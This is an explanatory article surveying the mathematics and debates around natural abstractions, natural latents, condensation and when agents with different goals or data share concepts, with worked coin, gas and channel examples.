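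Information can also survive when no single step is perfect. Suppose someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one, then throws the old one away. They do the same with each new string, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. With only one string per generation, the errors would add up to 10σ after 100 generations. But with the number of strings doubling each time, the new errors increasingly cancel out in the average. The variance of the average is

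σ²·(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …),

which never exceeds σ². However many generations pass, the average length of the strings is as good as a single measurement of the original.

Chan, who formally proved the theorem for *Natural Abstractions*, and his co-authors Lang and Jenner think it is easy to read too much into the theorem. In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, part of the appendix to their review, they point out that fₙ(Mₙ) is just the set of probabilities that someone who hears Mₙ should give to the possible original messages. The theorem therefore means that these probabilities eventually stop changing. One commenter on Wentworth's post found the mathematics "pretty tautological" for this reason.

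The theorem puts no limit on how much information survives. If everyone repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still applies, and the "summary" that survives is the whole message. Wentworth has sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect short summaries, which Chan, Lang and Jenner consider a mistake. The theorem doesn't explain why a few variables can summarize a gas, and Wentworth would need other evidence to show that trees and windows also have short summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner also note that a deterministic constraint may fail to hold exactly at every step. In the string example, two successive averages get closer but are practically never equal.

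Another weakness is that the theorem is about infinitely long chains. Wentworth acknowledged this in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) and proposed a replacement that works at finite distances. It concerns a network of variables in which each is directly related only to its neighbours. A computer starts with a typical state of the network and repeatedly redraws each variable at random, using only the current values of its neighbours. In each round, influence can spread at most one link. If two groups of variables are at least 2T links apart, only the starting state can have affected both after T rounds, so the groups are independent once the starting state is known.

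This result is exact, but the starting state contains a value for every variable in the network. Finding a short approximate summary of that state was still an open problem when Wentworth wrote the post.

### A conserved quantity that one coin can hide

Energy is useful partly because it is conserved and partly because an observer can estimate it from incomplete data. In a gas in equilibrium, a random sample of 10,000 molecules gives the average kinetic energy to within about 0.8%, however many molecules the gas contains.

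In the coin example from the comments on Wentworth's 2025 post, the laws of physics always turn over an even number of coins, and each coin has about a one-in-three chance of being turned over at each step. This random turning eventually erases everything about the original row except its parity, so parity is exactly the information that the Telephone Theorem picks out. But an observer who can't see one of the coins can't determine the parity, so information can last without being robust to missing data.

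The majority has the opposite properties. About 90% of the time, an observer who misses a tenth of the coins can still guess which side most of them show. But the majority matches the original only 61% of the time after one step, and about 50.1% of the time after five.

| Quantity | Stays the same over time | Can be estimated with some inputs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of an isolated gas | Yes | Yes |
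| Parity of all the coins | Yes | No |
| Majority of the coins | No | Yes |
| Parity of the first half of the coins | No | No |

The commenter who proposed the example used it to argue that symmetry can't fully explain insensitivity. In Wentworth's later theory, one should be able to work out a shared variable from part of the data, and knowing the variable should make the parts independent of each other. Energy roughly satisfies both conditions. Parity fails the first because seeing all but one of the coins reveals nothing about it, and fails the second because someone who knows the parity and all but one of the coins can work out the last coin.

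The commenter who had proposed symmetry replied that parity seemed to play the same role for the coins as energy does for the gas. Someone who knows the parity now can rule out half of all possible rows at any future time. This commenter thought the purpose of insensitivity was to make such predictions possible, and that a concept could be natural without meeting the conditions of Wentworth's later theory. They also complained that the objection relied on an intuition about insensitivity that nobody had formalised.

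Both commenters had a point, because "insensitive" can refer to different kinds of change. Parity stays the same as the coins change under the laws of physics, but it depends on every coin, including any that an observer fails to see. An agent that once saw every coin could predict the parity at any later time, and two such agents would always agree on it. But Wentworth's agents have incomplete data, so for them conservation is only an additional advantage, useful when they observe at different times or want to make predictions.

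### Attempts to rank quantities by how well they last

Wentworth had asked for a way to measure how sensitive each quantity in any system is. The commenter who favoured symmetry started from Noether's theorem, which connects conserved quantities to symmetries. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics don't change over time. Similarly, a handwritten 7 is still a 7 if the writer slants it a little. But real concepts rarely have exact symmetries. For example, a 7 gradually turns into a 1 as its top stroke gets shorter.

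To allow for approximate symmetries, the commenter proposed the information bottleneck. Let X be an image and Y the property of interest, such as which digit it shows. The method looks for a summary g(X) that maximises

I(Y;g(X)) − β·I(g(X);X).

The first term rewards information the summary keeps about Y, and the second penalises every bit it keeps about the image. A larger β removes more detail from the summary.

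Another commenter found an error in the reasoning that led from symmetry to this formula. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y its opposite. X carries one bit of information about Y, and turning the coin over doesn't change that. But a summary of X that treats heads and tails as equivalent contains no information about Y. The commenter who proposed the method later suggested a different definition of symmetry. They also acknowledged that mutual information is hard to estimate, which makes training fragile, and said that the method can help find an ontology but doesn't explain where that ontology comes from.

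The bottleneck doesn't solve the coin problem either. If X is the whole row now and Y is the whole row much later, parity is the only useful thing to keep, so the method selects it for any β below 1. It would reject parity only if the summary had to work with some coins hidden. Someone also has to choose Y and β, so two agents with different interests could get different summaries.

Another proposal used Koopman operators, which describe how functions of a system change over time instead of how its state changes. The operator K replaces a function f with the best prediction of f one step later. For some functions, called eigenfunctions, this only multiplies f by a number:

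Kf = λf.

If λ is 1, the quantity is conserved. If λ is 0.99, its predictable part shrinks by 1% per step, and if λ is 0.1, only 1% remains after two steps. Ranking eigenfunctions by decay rate therefore orders them from conserved to quickly unpredictable. The operator can also identify groups of functions that predict one another. A pendulum's position isn't conserved, for example, but its position and velocity together predict the future values of both.

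For the coins, with heads and tails written as +1 and −1, the eigenfunctions are the parities of different sets of coins. For a set of d coins out of a large number n,

λ ≈ (1/3)^d + (1/3)^(n−d).

A single coin has a λ of about 1/3, and so does the parity of all the coins except one. The parity of all n coins has a λ of exactly 1, so the Koopman ranking puts it first among non-constant functions, while noise stability would put it last. The Koopman ranking measures conservation well but does not detect sensitivity to missing inputs. The commenter who suggested it mentioned a related weakness, that it relates quantities at different times within one run of a system but does not compare runs with slightly different starting conditions.

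Wentworth had tried something similar with the network in *The Lightcone Theorem*, looking for the information that decays most slowly as the computer redraws the variables. Standard eigenfunctions make it easy to combine many rounds of redrawing, but they work badly with measures of information because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a huge negative number. Taking logarithms first helps with this but makes the rounds harder to combine.

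### Genes, documents and locked doors

When Wentworth presented the billiard example in an earlier post, one commenter objected that it doesn't cover concepts such as a document's accuracy. Evidence about an ancient event may be so completely lost that even a good historian can't tell whether an account of it is true, yet people still use the word "accurate". Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems does not produce all human abstractions, but he thought that a broader version of the idea, in which abstractions summarise whatever information is relevant far away, would include "accurate". The relevant information would then be about how people's models correspond to the world.

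Another commenter argued that many arbitrary details survive chaos. Genes can have almost any effect, and they persist because cells copy them digitally. People also protect things they want to keep. A chair left in a field may soon blow away or rot, but its owner can put it indoors, lock the door and rely on a society that respects private property. Wentworth replied that genes and agency are perfectly good abstractions, because an abstraction doesn't have to describe a whole system the way temperature does and can summarise a small part of it.

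This reply shows that genes fit the theory, but it also makes the theory less restrictive. The human genome has about three billion letters, and changing just one causes sickle-cell disease in a child who inherits the change from both parents. If arbitrary details can last this well, conservation won't always reduce the world to a few variables. Genes do pass the test of missing inputs, since almost every cell with a nucleus has a copy and a doctor needs only a small sample. A document in a locked drawer may last just as long, but it fails the test if it is the only copy, because nobody without the key can read it.

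## Redundant information and translation between agents' models

Genes pass the test of missing inputs because their information is redundant: it exists in many copies. *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner, summarises the mathematical side of Wentworth's programme as the hypothesis that natural abstractions are functions of conserved or redundant information. The theory of natural latents, which Wentworth developed with David Lorell, is the most complete account of the redundant kind. It also addresses when one agent can translate its concepts into those of another whose model of the world may work quite differently, which is a harder problem than agreeing about an apple on a table.

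Predictions alone don't determine what is inside a model, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Suppose one agent thinks a coin has a hidden bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Another has no notion of bias and gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). The two agents will always make the same predictions, so no experiment with the coin could show which of them believes in biases.

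### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) divides the data into parts X₁, X₂ and so on. A latent, Λ, is a hidden variable that an agent adds to its model to explain these parts.

A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known. For instance, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because early rolls help predict later ones only by giving evidence about the bias.

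A latent is redundant if each part determines it alone, so that H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. If the parts are small patches of a picture of a bike, the bike's colour is redundant because any one patch shows it. (The patches have to come from the painted frame, since a patch of tyre looks black on almost any bike.)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, divided into well-separated chunks that each contain a great many molecules. The temperature is redundant because it can be measured almost exactly from any chunk. It also mediates between the chunks, because chaos destroys any other connection between molecules in distant chunks.

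### When Alice can guarantee a translation

The theory rests on a short theorem that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). If we fix the value of Λ, then X₁ and X₂ become independent, and so do f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), yet f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. If Λ′ could still be red or blue with equal probability, independence would make f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) differ half the time. They can be both independent and equal only if Λ′ has a single possible value once Λ is fixed, so Λ determines Λ′.

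Every mediator therefore determines a natural latent, and a natural latent determines everything redundant. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa.

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

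The "if" half follows from the theorem above, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ as his latent. It is a mediator because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

The second half of the theorem depends on the case where Bob's model "explains" the data by copying part of it. If Alice knows that Bob's model is more sensible, she may not need a natural latent. For example, two agents who both believe in biased coins share the concept of bias, even though no finite run of flips determines the bias exactly. The theorem identifies the concepts that would survive translation into any model, and agents could well share others.

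The theorem also doesn't imply that Bob uses Alice's concept. If his latent lists the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of gas, the temperature is a function of it, but he may never have calculated the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that he would use it. A system with limited bandwidth should favour the smallest variable that lets it predict one part from another, and a system that can't rely on any one input should track what is redundant. Both pressures favour a natural latent where one exists.

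### Approximate versions

Real variables rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the largest uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part. With two parts, if a mediator has error ε_med and a redundant variable has error ε_red, then knowing the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

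Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, takes the median (the majority value), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. A more careful proof lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.041 bits.

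In this example, the majorities of the two batches agree about 98% of the time, although the batches share no flips. If Carol knew that the coin was fair, the majorities would agree only half the time.

The majority is still not a natural latent, because it accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the two batches share. Someone who knows that most of the first batch were heads can learn more about the second batch by finding out whether the first had 510 heads or 990.

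### How redundancy relates to insensitivity

Redundancy is a strong form of insensitivity, because an observer can lose every part except one and still know the value. A weaker form requires only that the observer still know the value after losing any one part. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used the weaker form, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains the switch to the stronger one. A comment on an older post, also called *Natural Latents*, describes the weaker form in terms of insensitivity. People in a sample can vary a great deal, but an average should hardly change if any one of them is dropped.

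The argument that gives Bob an odd latent also works for the weak form. In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), Bob's latent consists of all the features in a spreadsheet except one. This mediates between the features, so Alice's latent must be a function of the remaining features, whichever one Bob leaves out. But the resulting guarantee is also weaker, since Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latent and some independent noise.

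The table shows how well both forms of redundancy hold for about a million independent fair coins. The second column gives the uncertainty that remains if an observer misses the one coin that matters most. The third gives the uncertainty that remains if they see only the less helpful half of the coins. The last gives the mediation error between the two halves.

| Variable | Missing one coin | Seeing one half | Mediation error |
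|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Majority | 0.0008 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.44 bits |
| One chosen coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parity fails every test, including mediation, because independent coins become dependent once their parity is known. Majority passes the weak test easily but fails the strong one.

A feature that copies a single coin fails both tests, although it is the balanced feature on which two observers with noisy copies of the coins agree most often. Noise stability is an average over which coins are copied wrongly, and the chosen coin is usually copied correctly. Redundancy has to hold whichever part is missing, so it rules out a feature that depends on a single pixel, which was an awkward case for the original argument.

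The constant passes every test only because independent coins have nothing in common. If the coins shared an unknown bias, a constant would explain none of the dependence between them and would fail the mediation test. Unlike insensitivity, mediation therefore gives a reason to prefer "apple" to a function that always outputs 0.

Physics offers some reason to expect strong redundancy for ordinary objects. Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism explains how many observers can agree about an object even though quantum measurements generally disturb what they measure. Each observer intercepts a small part of the object's environment, usually scattered light, instead of interacting with the object directly. Every such part holds a record of certain properties of the object, such as its position. Zurek and Jess Riedel calculated that one microsecond of sunlight leaves about a hundred million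 records of the position of a dust grain a micrometre across. Observers need nearly the whole environment to get information about quantum superpositions, much as with parity. A stricter form of the theory, called spectrum broadcast structure, also requires the parts of the environment to be independent given the object's state, so that the state mediates between them.

### Different data, same expectations

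Wentworth's original insensitivity argument starts with agents who have different data. The translatability theorem instead assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, and on where X₁ ends and X₂ begins.

These premises are compatible up to a point. Alice might see only X₁ today and Bob only X₂, as long as both have the same expectations about how X₁ and X₂ are related. If Λ is redundant, each can work out its value and they will agree. This step doesn't use mediation, and it is the part of the theory closest to the insensitivity argument. Mediation matters when Alice wants to know that her concept has a counterpart in Bob's model.

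Agents with different senses or histories may not have the same expectations. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on petals, and most people have no expectations about what those patterns look like. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by requiring agreement only about X₁ and X₂, which need not be everything the agents observe. This leaves open how agents come to agree about those parts, or to divide them in the same way.

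How the data is divided can greatly affect how redundant a concept is. Consider 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything. An observer who sees one flip is missing about 4.1 bits of what the other flips would reveal about the bias. An observer who sees 500 is missing half a bit, and one who sees 999 is missing only about 0.0007 bits. The bias is therefore far from redundant over single flips but much closer to redundant over two large batches, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks. Similarly, a chunk of ten gas molecules would give the temperature only to within about 26%.

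### How close to natural a latent can be

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some feature that can be determined with certainty from either one alone. That feature is their Gács–Körner common part, which even slight noise usually reduces to a constant.

*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects the other condition to Aaron Wyner's 1975 work. Wyner asked for the least information a variable must contain to explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. A variable that achieves this minimum is the simplest exact mediator. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in ten. Their common part contains 0 bits, their mutual information is 0.53 bits, and the simplest mediator contains 0.87 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when these three quantities are equal.

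A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out how the errors trade off. It uses a softer measure of redundancy, namely what one view would still teach an observer about Λ after they have seen the other. For any two views, these errors satisfy

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The last term is the mediation error. If it is zero, the redundancy errors add up to the information in the latent minus the information the views share. For the noisy coin, that is at least 0.87 − 0.53 = 0.34 bits, or 0.17 bits per view if the two errors are equal.

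When the views follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the whole trade-off has a formula. If the latent leaves a correlation of r between the views unexplained, the redundancy error for at least one view is no less than

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

For an exact mediator, r is 0, so the error approaches half a bit as the views become almost identical. Suppose Alice and Bob have equally long runs of flips from a coin of unknown bias. Bob's run doubles Alice's data, which halves the variance of her estimate and so reduces her uncertainty by half a bit, however many flips she already has. Allowing some mediation error reduces the larger of the two kinds of error, but for nearly identical views it can't go below about 0.21 bits.

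How much this matters depends on the concept. At a correlation of 0.999, the views share about 4.5 bits, so a fifth of a bit is a modest loss. But two agents still can't share a quantity to the full precision their combined data would allow, and may have to use coarser categories such as "hot" and "cold". The *Introduction* to the series also says that the real universe isn't even approximately a joint bell curve.

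This softer measure ignores randomness in Λ that neither view reveals, whereas the 2025 theorem needs a latent that the data nearly determine. For a long time, nobody knew whether a good softer latent always implied a good stricter one. The forum version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof in 2025, then withdrew it because of a fatal flaw. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that, for any two finite variables, a stricter latent always exists with a total error at most 1,771 times that of the softer one. Others soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest the true value is about 2. With a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits in the softer latent guarantees only that the stricter one's error is at most about 1 bit, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. A factor of 2 would make the guarantee very useful.

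### Tiny mixtures

The theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require Alice and Bob to make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that even a small difference in their predictions can lead them to completely different latents.

Suppose a channel carries a million random bits. Its output is identical to the input if it works, and random and unrelated to the input if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that it works and assigns a probability of 1/2⁵⁰ to its being broken, while Bob assigns that probability to its working. Their predictions are about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, so data from the kind of channel Alice expects would provide about 50 bits of evidence against Bob's view, and vice versa.

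For Alice, the message is an almost perfect natural latent, since it can be read from either end of the channel. For Bob, the two ends are unrelated, so the natural latent is empty. Each latent has an error of only about a billionth of a bit under its owner's beliefs, but the two latents differ by a million bits. A larger channel could make this gap arbitrarily large. To keep the errors as small, the disagreement between Alice and Bob would have to grow by only about one bit each time the channel doubled in size.

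Commenters doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short scientific paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a subject. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the two hypotheses and consider how likely each was. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* adds that the agents could settle such a disagreement by experiment. Comparing both ends of the channel once would be enough, because a broken channel has a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of reproducing the message.

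The replies are convincing for two agents who can run the experiment. They help less if each agent sees only one end of the channel, which is closer to the situation that motivated Wentworth's argument. In that case, neither agent can tell from its own data whether the other end matches, so their different prior beliefs may persist.

One partial mathematical remedy is to build the latent by resampling, drawing a new value for each part of the data from its probabilities given the other parts. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents are still very different most of the time, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each possible value would imply about the data. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* later added a general bound for this method, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. Another partial remedy was motivated by the question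 of what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that a latent that stays natural when the proportions of a mixture change is also natural for each distribution in the mixture.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share, but most things share information in more complicated ways. Two photographs of a tree may both show its shape and species, while a third shows only its species. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many latents at once, each affecting a different set of variables.

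*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) uses the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. A notebook on differential equations might have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that a clerk answering questions about both fetches the shared material only once. With a perfect condensation, clerks never fetch more information than the answers contain.

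Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must have approximately corresponding notebooks. The result resembles the one for natural latents because a perfect condensation also requires redundancy. The answer to any one question with a given notebook's tag must determine what that notebook adds to the more general notebooks.

Sometimes no arrangement of notebooks lets a clerk answer every set of questions by fetching only as many bits as the answers contain. Parity is an example. Suppose visitors can ask how the first of two coins landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain only 2 bits. If the clerk keeps a separate notebook for each question, answering all three means fetching 3 bits. Keeping one notebook per coin avoids this redundancy, but the clerk then has to fetch 2 bits to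 give the 1-bit answer about whether the coins match.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a looser condition called almost perfect condensation. An observer must be able to reconstruct a latent from any large enough group of the observations that the latent affects, and the minimum size is adjustable. This condition lies between the weak and strong forms of redundancy. It also specifies how many inputs an observer may miss, which the insensitivity argument left open.

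For example, suppose someone draws several dice from a bag of biased dice and records only the sums of rolls of two dice at a time. If each die contributes to enough sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, an observer can miss some of the sums and still estimate every bias. Eisenstat expects two condensations of such data to match latent by latent. If some latents affect nearly the same observations, it takes a small group of latents in one model to determine each latent in the other.

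Ordinary scenes are harder. Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree, with one latent for its overall position and shape and others for its branches. An observer who sees nothing near a branch may not know the tree's shape well, so the definition should count that area as important evidence about the tree. But to keep the two concepts separate, the tree's shape should also be recoverable without the details of the branch. Both demands are easy to meet if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but they conflict when the sizes are similar. Eisenstat thinks many natural sources of data, including the colours at different points in a visual scene, probably lack an almost perfect condensation.

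## Is insensitivity enough to make a function a shared concept?

*$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* requires shared features to be insensitive to details. This rules out some functions, but meeting the requirement isn't enough to make a function a shared concept. The requirement may also rule out too many functions, because people share some concepts whose values they can't work out.

### Understanding a word without knowing whether it applies

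Whether the number of grains on a beach is odd and whether a document about a long-lost event is accurate are both cases of this. Wentworth replied that "accurate" concerns how people's models correspond to the world, and the same is true of "unpredictable". "This tree is 8 metres tall" is about a tree, whereas "this tree's height next year is unpredictable" is about how well somebody's model of the tree can match it. Wentworth expected his theory to cover such words but did not work out how.

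As with "odd", the explanation may be that people learn what accuracy is from cases they can check, such as a map of their own street, and then apply the word to cases they can't. If so, they need to agree only on the values of the simpler features they build the concept from.

Wentworth also distinguishes between knowing that a variable exists and knowing its value. Before anyone could sequence DNA, people could infer that the trees of one species had something in common that made them alike and able to interbreed. They had a concept of the species' genome without knowing any of its sequence. Anyone who sequences a moderate-sized sample of the trees will get nearly the same answer, so the genome passes the test of missing inputs once people have the right instruments. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a forum post about when agents with different goals want the same information, adds that an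 agent can reason about a genome too large for it to store. But it leaves open whether an agent can do the same with concepts so complex that it couldn't even store a label for them.

People disagree about how easy it must be to get the evidence for a shared concept. One online dispute used the example of the whitebark pine, which grows as a sprawling shrub on harsh mountainsides and as an upright tree in milder places. Suppose most people who use the name have seen only the shrubs and apply it to any shrubby pine. One participant thought the species was still a natural concept, since anyone who studied more than the plants' shape would need it. Another thought people should use categories that their listeners can apply. The insensitivity argument favours the second view, because it is about what agents can agree on with the data they have.

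### Parity as a single input

Whether a function is sensitive also depends on what counts as an input. Take three fair coin flips, a, b and c, written as 0s and 1s, and replace a with the parity of all three:

(a, b, c) → (p, b, c), where p = a + b + c mod 2.

Replacing a with p loses no information, because p, b and c together determine a. The new inputs are also independent fair coin flips, so their probabilities don't reveal which description came first. But the parity of the original flips is now the single input p, and a, which used to be an input, is now the parity of all three new inputs.

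Under this particular change, the majority of the old inputs is also the majority of the new ones for any odd number of inputs, except that p may have to be negated, depending on that number. The flip a can affect the majority only when the others are tied. In that case we know how many of the others are 1s, so p determines a.

Other ways of recording the same coins make majority very sensitive. Suppose someone records a long row of n coins by noting whether each coin matches the next, and then how the last one landed. These n notes are again independent fair bits that determine the whole row. But changing one note flips that coin and every coin before it. Averaged over all the notes, this changes the majority about half the time, so majority now has a total influence of about n/2, like a random function. An observer who misses a tenth of the notes can hardly do better than guess the majority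 at random.

Every balanced function is a single-input function in some description, because the strings can be relabeled so that the first bit of each new label is the function's output. The counting theorem is true in every description, but which functions are exceptions depends on the description. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about induction in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things first examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. To someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would be the contrived word, since they could define it only by mentioning the date.

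A defender of the insensitivity argument can reply that physics favours some descriptions. Sensitivity matters because agents lose data, and they lose it through physical causes. A thumb over a lens hides neighbouring pixels, and a coin that rolls under the sofa hides only its own value. No ordinary accident turns over every coin to the left of the one it hits. Physical effects spread from place to place, so it makes sense to count inputs by where they are. *Natural Abstraction* treats the world as a plain set of possible states and names local structure as the first thing missing, since even the idea of information that is relevant "far away" needs some notion of distance.

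However, locality doesn't always make parity hard to observe. In many houses, several switches control the same landing light, and flipping any of them turns it on or off. The light's state is the parity of the switches, up to a negation. Two people on the landing will agree about whether the light is on without seeing the switches, because the wiring makes a sensitive function of the switches visible. What agents can share therefore depends on which combinations of details physical processes deliver to their senses, and insensitivity to a fixed list of basic details is a poor proxy for this.

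### Robust features nobody needs

Other functions besides the constant function are robust but useless. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of the centre of the American population, the point with half of the people on either side. Losing a few thousand census forms would hardly move it, and anyone with the remaining forms could calculate it, but it explains very little.

Robust features can also be combined in endless ways. If two agents can both estimate a gear's speed and temperature, they can estimate 0.3 times the speed plus 0.7 times the temperature, or any other mixture. *Natural Abstractions* uses this example to explain why Wentworth also needs to claim that the abstractions agents use form a roughly discrete set. Insensitivity can't single out such a set, because changing a mixture's weights slightly changes its robustness only slightly.

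An obvious second criterion is that a concept should help with prediction. This excludes the constant function if the concept has to predict something outside itself, but someone still has to choose what it should predict. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows how this choice can go wrong. Active inference is a theory in which one objective governs both an agent's beliefs and its actions. In some environments, an agent following this objective prefers a worse action because that action produces many distinct observations.

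Another kind of agent scores a set of categories by how well it can predict which of its own categories will come next. This can favour coarse categories, which leave less to predict. The paper proves that such an agent may lump together two situations that call for different actions, and that it cannot discover the mistake from anything it later experiences through those categories. The paper proposes instead scoring categories by how well they predict the value of actions, which ties the categories to what the agent wants.

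*condensation and relevance* proposes a different criterion, local relevance, which requires that an agent be able to answer typical questions by looking up only a small part of what it knows. This is a reasonable description of what words are for, although which questions are typical depends on who is asking.

### When different goals need the same information

If usefulness is the second criterion, agents will share concepts only to the extent that different goals make the same information useful. *Natural Abstraction* models this as a game. An agent sees the state of the world, writes itself one of a limited number of messages, and later chooses an action knowing only the message. The agent's abstraction is its choice of which states get the same message. The question is when agents with different goals would choose the same abstraction.

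Without further assumptions, the messages that are useful for different goals have very little in common. The statistician David Blackwell proved that message A is at least as good as message B for every possible goal only if one could produce B from A, perhaps by adding noise. Even if A contains more bits, it may lack exactly what some agent needs from B. If two different schemes each sort the states into four groups, neither can be better for every goal.

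More agreement is possible if the agents act in a world where the same facts control many outcomes. In a concrete version of one of the post's examples, a machine displays one of four colours and one of five symbols, in any combination. An operator who can't see the display receives a message and presses a button. Each button shows a colour or a symbol. If that colour or symbol matches the display, the button delivers a particular prize, but the colour buttons fail 1% of the time.

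With four possible messages, every operator should want to hear the colour, whichever prize they prefer, because a colour button will then work 99% of the time. Symbol buttons would work at most 80% of the time, because four messages can't distinguish five symbols. With five possible messages, every operator should want to hear the symbol, because a symbol button will then always work. So operators with the same number of possible messages agree completely, but an operator with four and one with five share no information, because the colour and symbol are independent.

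Another of the post's examples is more encouraging for Wentworth. With four messages, one grouping of the states is best for every goal. With five to 13, agents with different goals add different distinctions, but they all keep the original four groups. With 14, they agree again. This roughly resembles a shared vocabulary with specialist additions. But these worlds were designed to produce particular results, and the post proves only a much weaker general claim, that agents tend to prefer information that gives them access to more outcomes.

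Having many goals also makes an agent's concepts less specific to any one goal. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs is all that matters, the frog does best to perceive pools as good or bad, and water that is too salty can look the same as water that is too fresh. If the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell these pools apart, so perceiving something closer to the actual salinity becomes more useful.

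Berke and colleagues were responding to Donald Hoffman's interface theory, which holds that evolution gives animals perceptions that track usefulness and usually don't resemble the world. *Objects of consciousness* compares a perceived lion to an icon on a computer desktop. Hoffman and others had supported the theory with simulations in which artificial foragers had a single goal, and those that perceived only payoffs won. Berke and colleagues gave their foragers several independent goals and found that, as the number of goals grew, the fittest foragers came to perceive the world as it was. This result depends on their assumption that perception doesn't change with the current goal. A frog that could see a pool one way when laying eggs and another way when feeding could keep both of its peculiar sets of categories.

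Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue long sequences of subgoals. Suppose an agent can handle any sequence of up to n subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. By offering it choices between two goals and watching which one it pursues, one can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

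√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the agent can handle 101 subgoals and succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 10 percentage points. The agent's choices therefore contain a fairly accurate model of its environment, whatever its design. But if an agent is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action, it may be impossible to infer anything about these probabilities from its choices.

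This supports Wentworth's view that general-purpose agents need to know much the same things. He has compared them to players who don't learn how to win a game until late in it, and who therefore benefit from first gathering information and resources that would help with almost any goal. However, the theorem assumes a given list of states that the agent can observe fully. It shows that two such agents would have similar estimates of which states lead to which, but not that they would group the states into the same concepts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete observations, which is closer to Wentworth's setting.

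### Sharing fragile features

Agents can also share more features if they talk to each other. Suppose Alice sees the first half of a million coins and Bob sees the second half. Neither can tell anything about the parity of the whole row, but both will know it if they tell each other the parity of their own halves, which takes one bit each. For Bob to be certain of the majority, Alice would generally have to tell him how many heads she saw, which takes about 19 bits. So parity takes less communication to share than the majority does, even though it is the hardest feature to agree on without communication.

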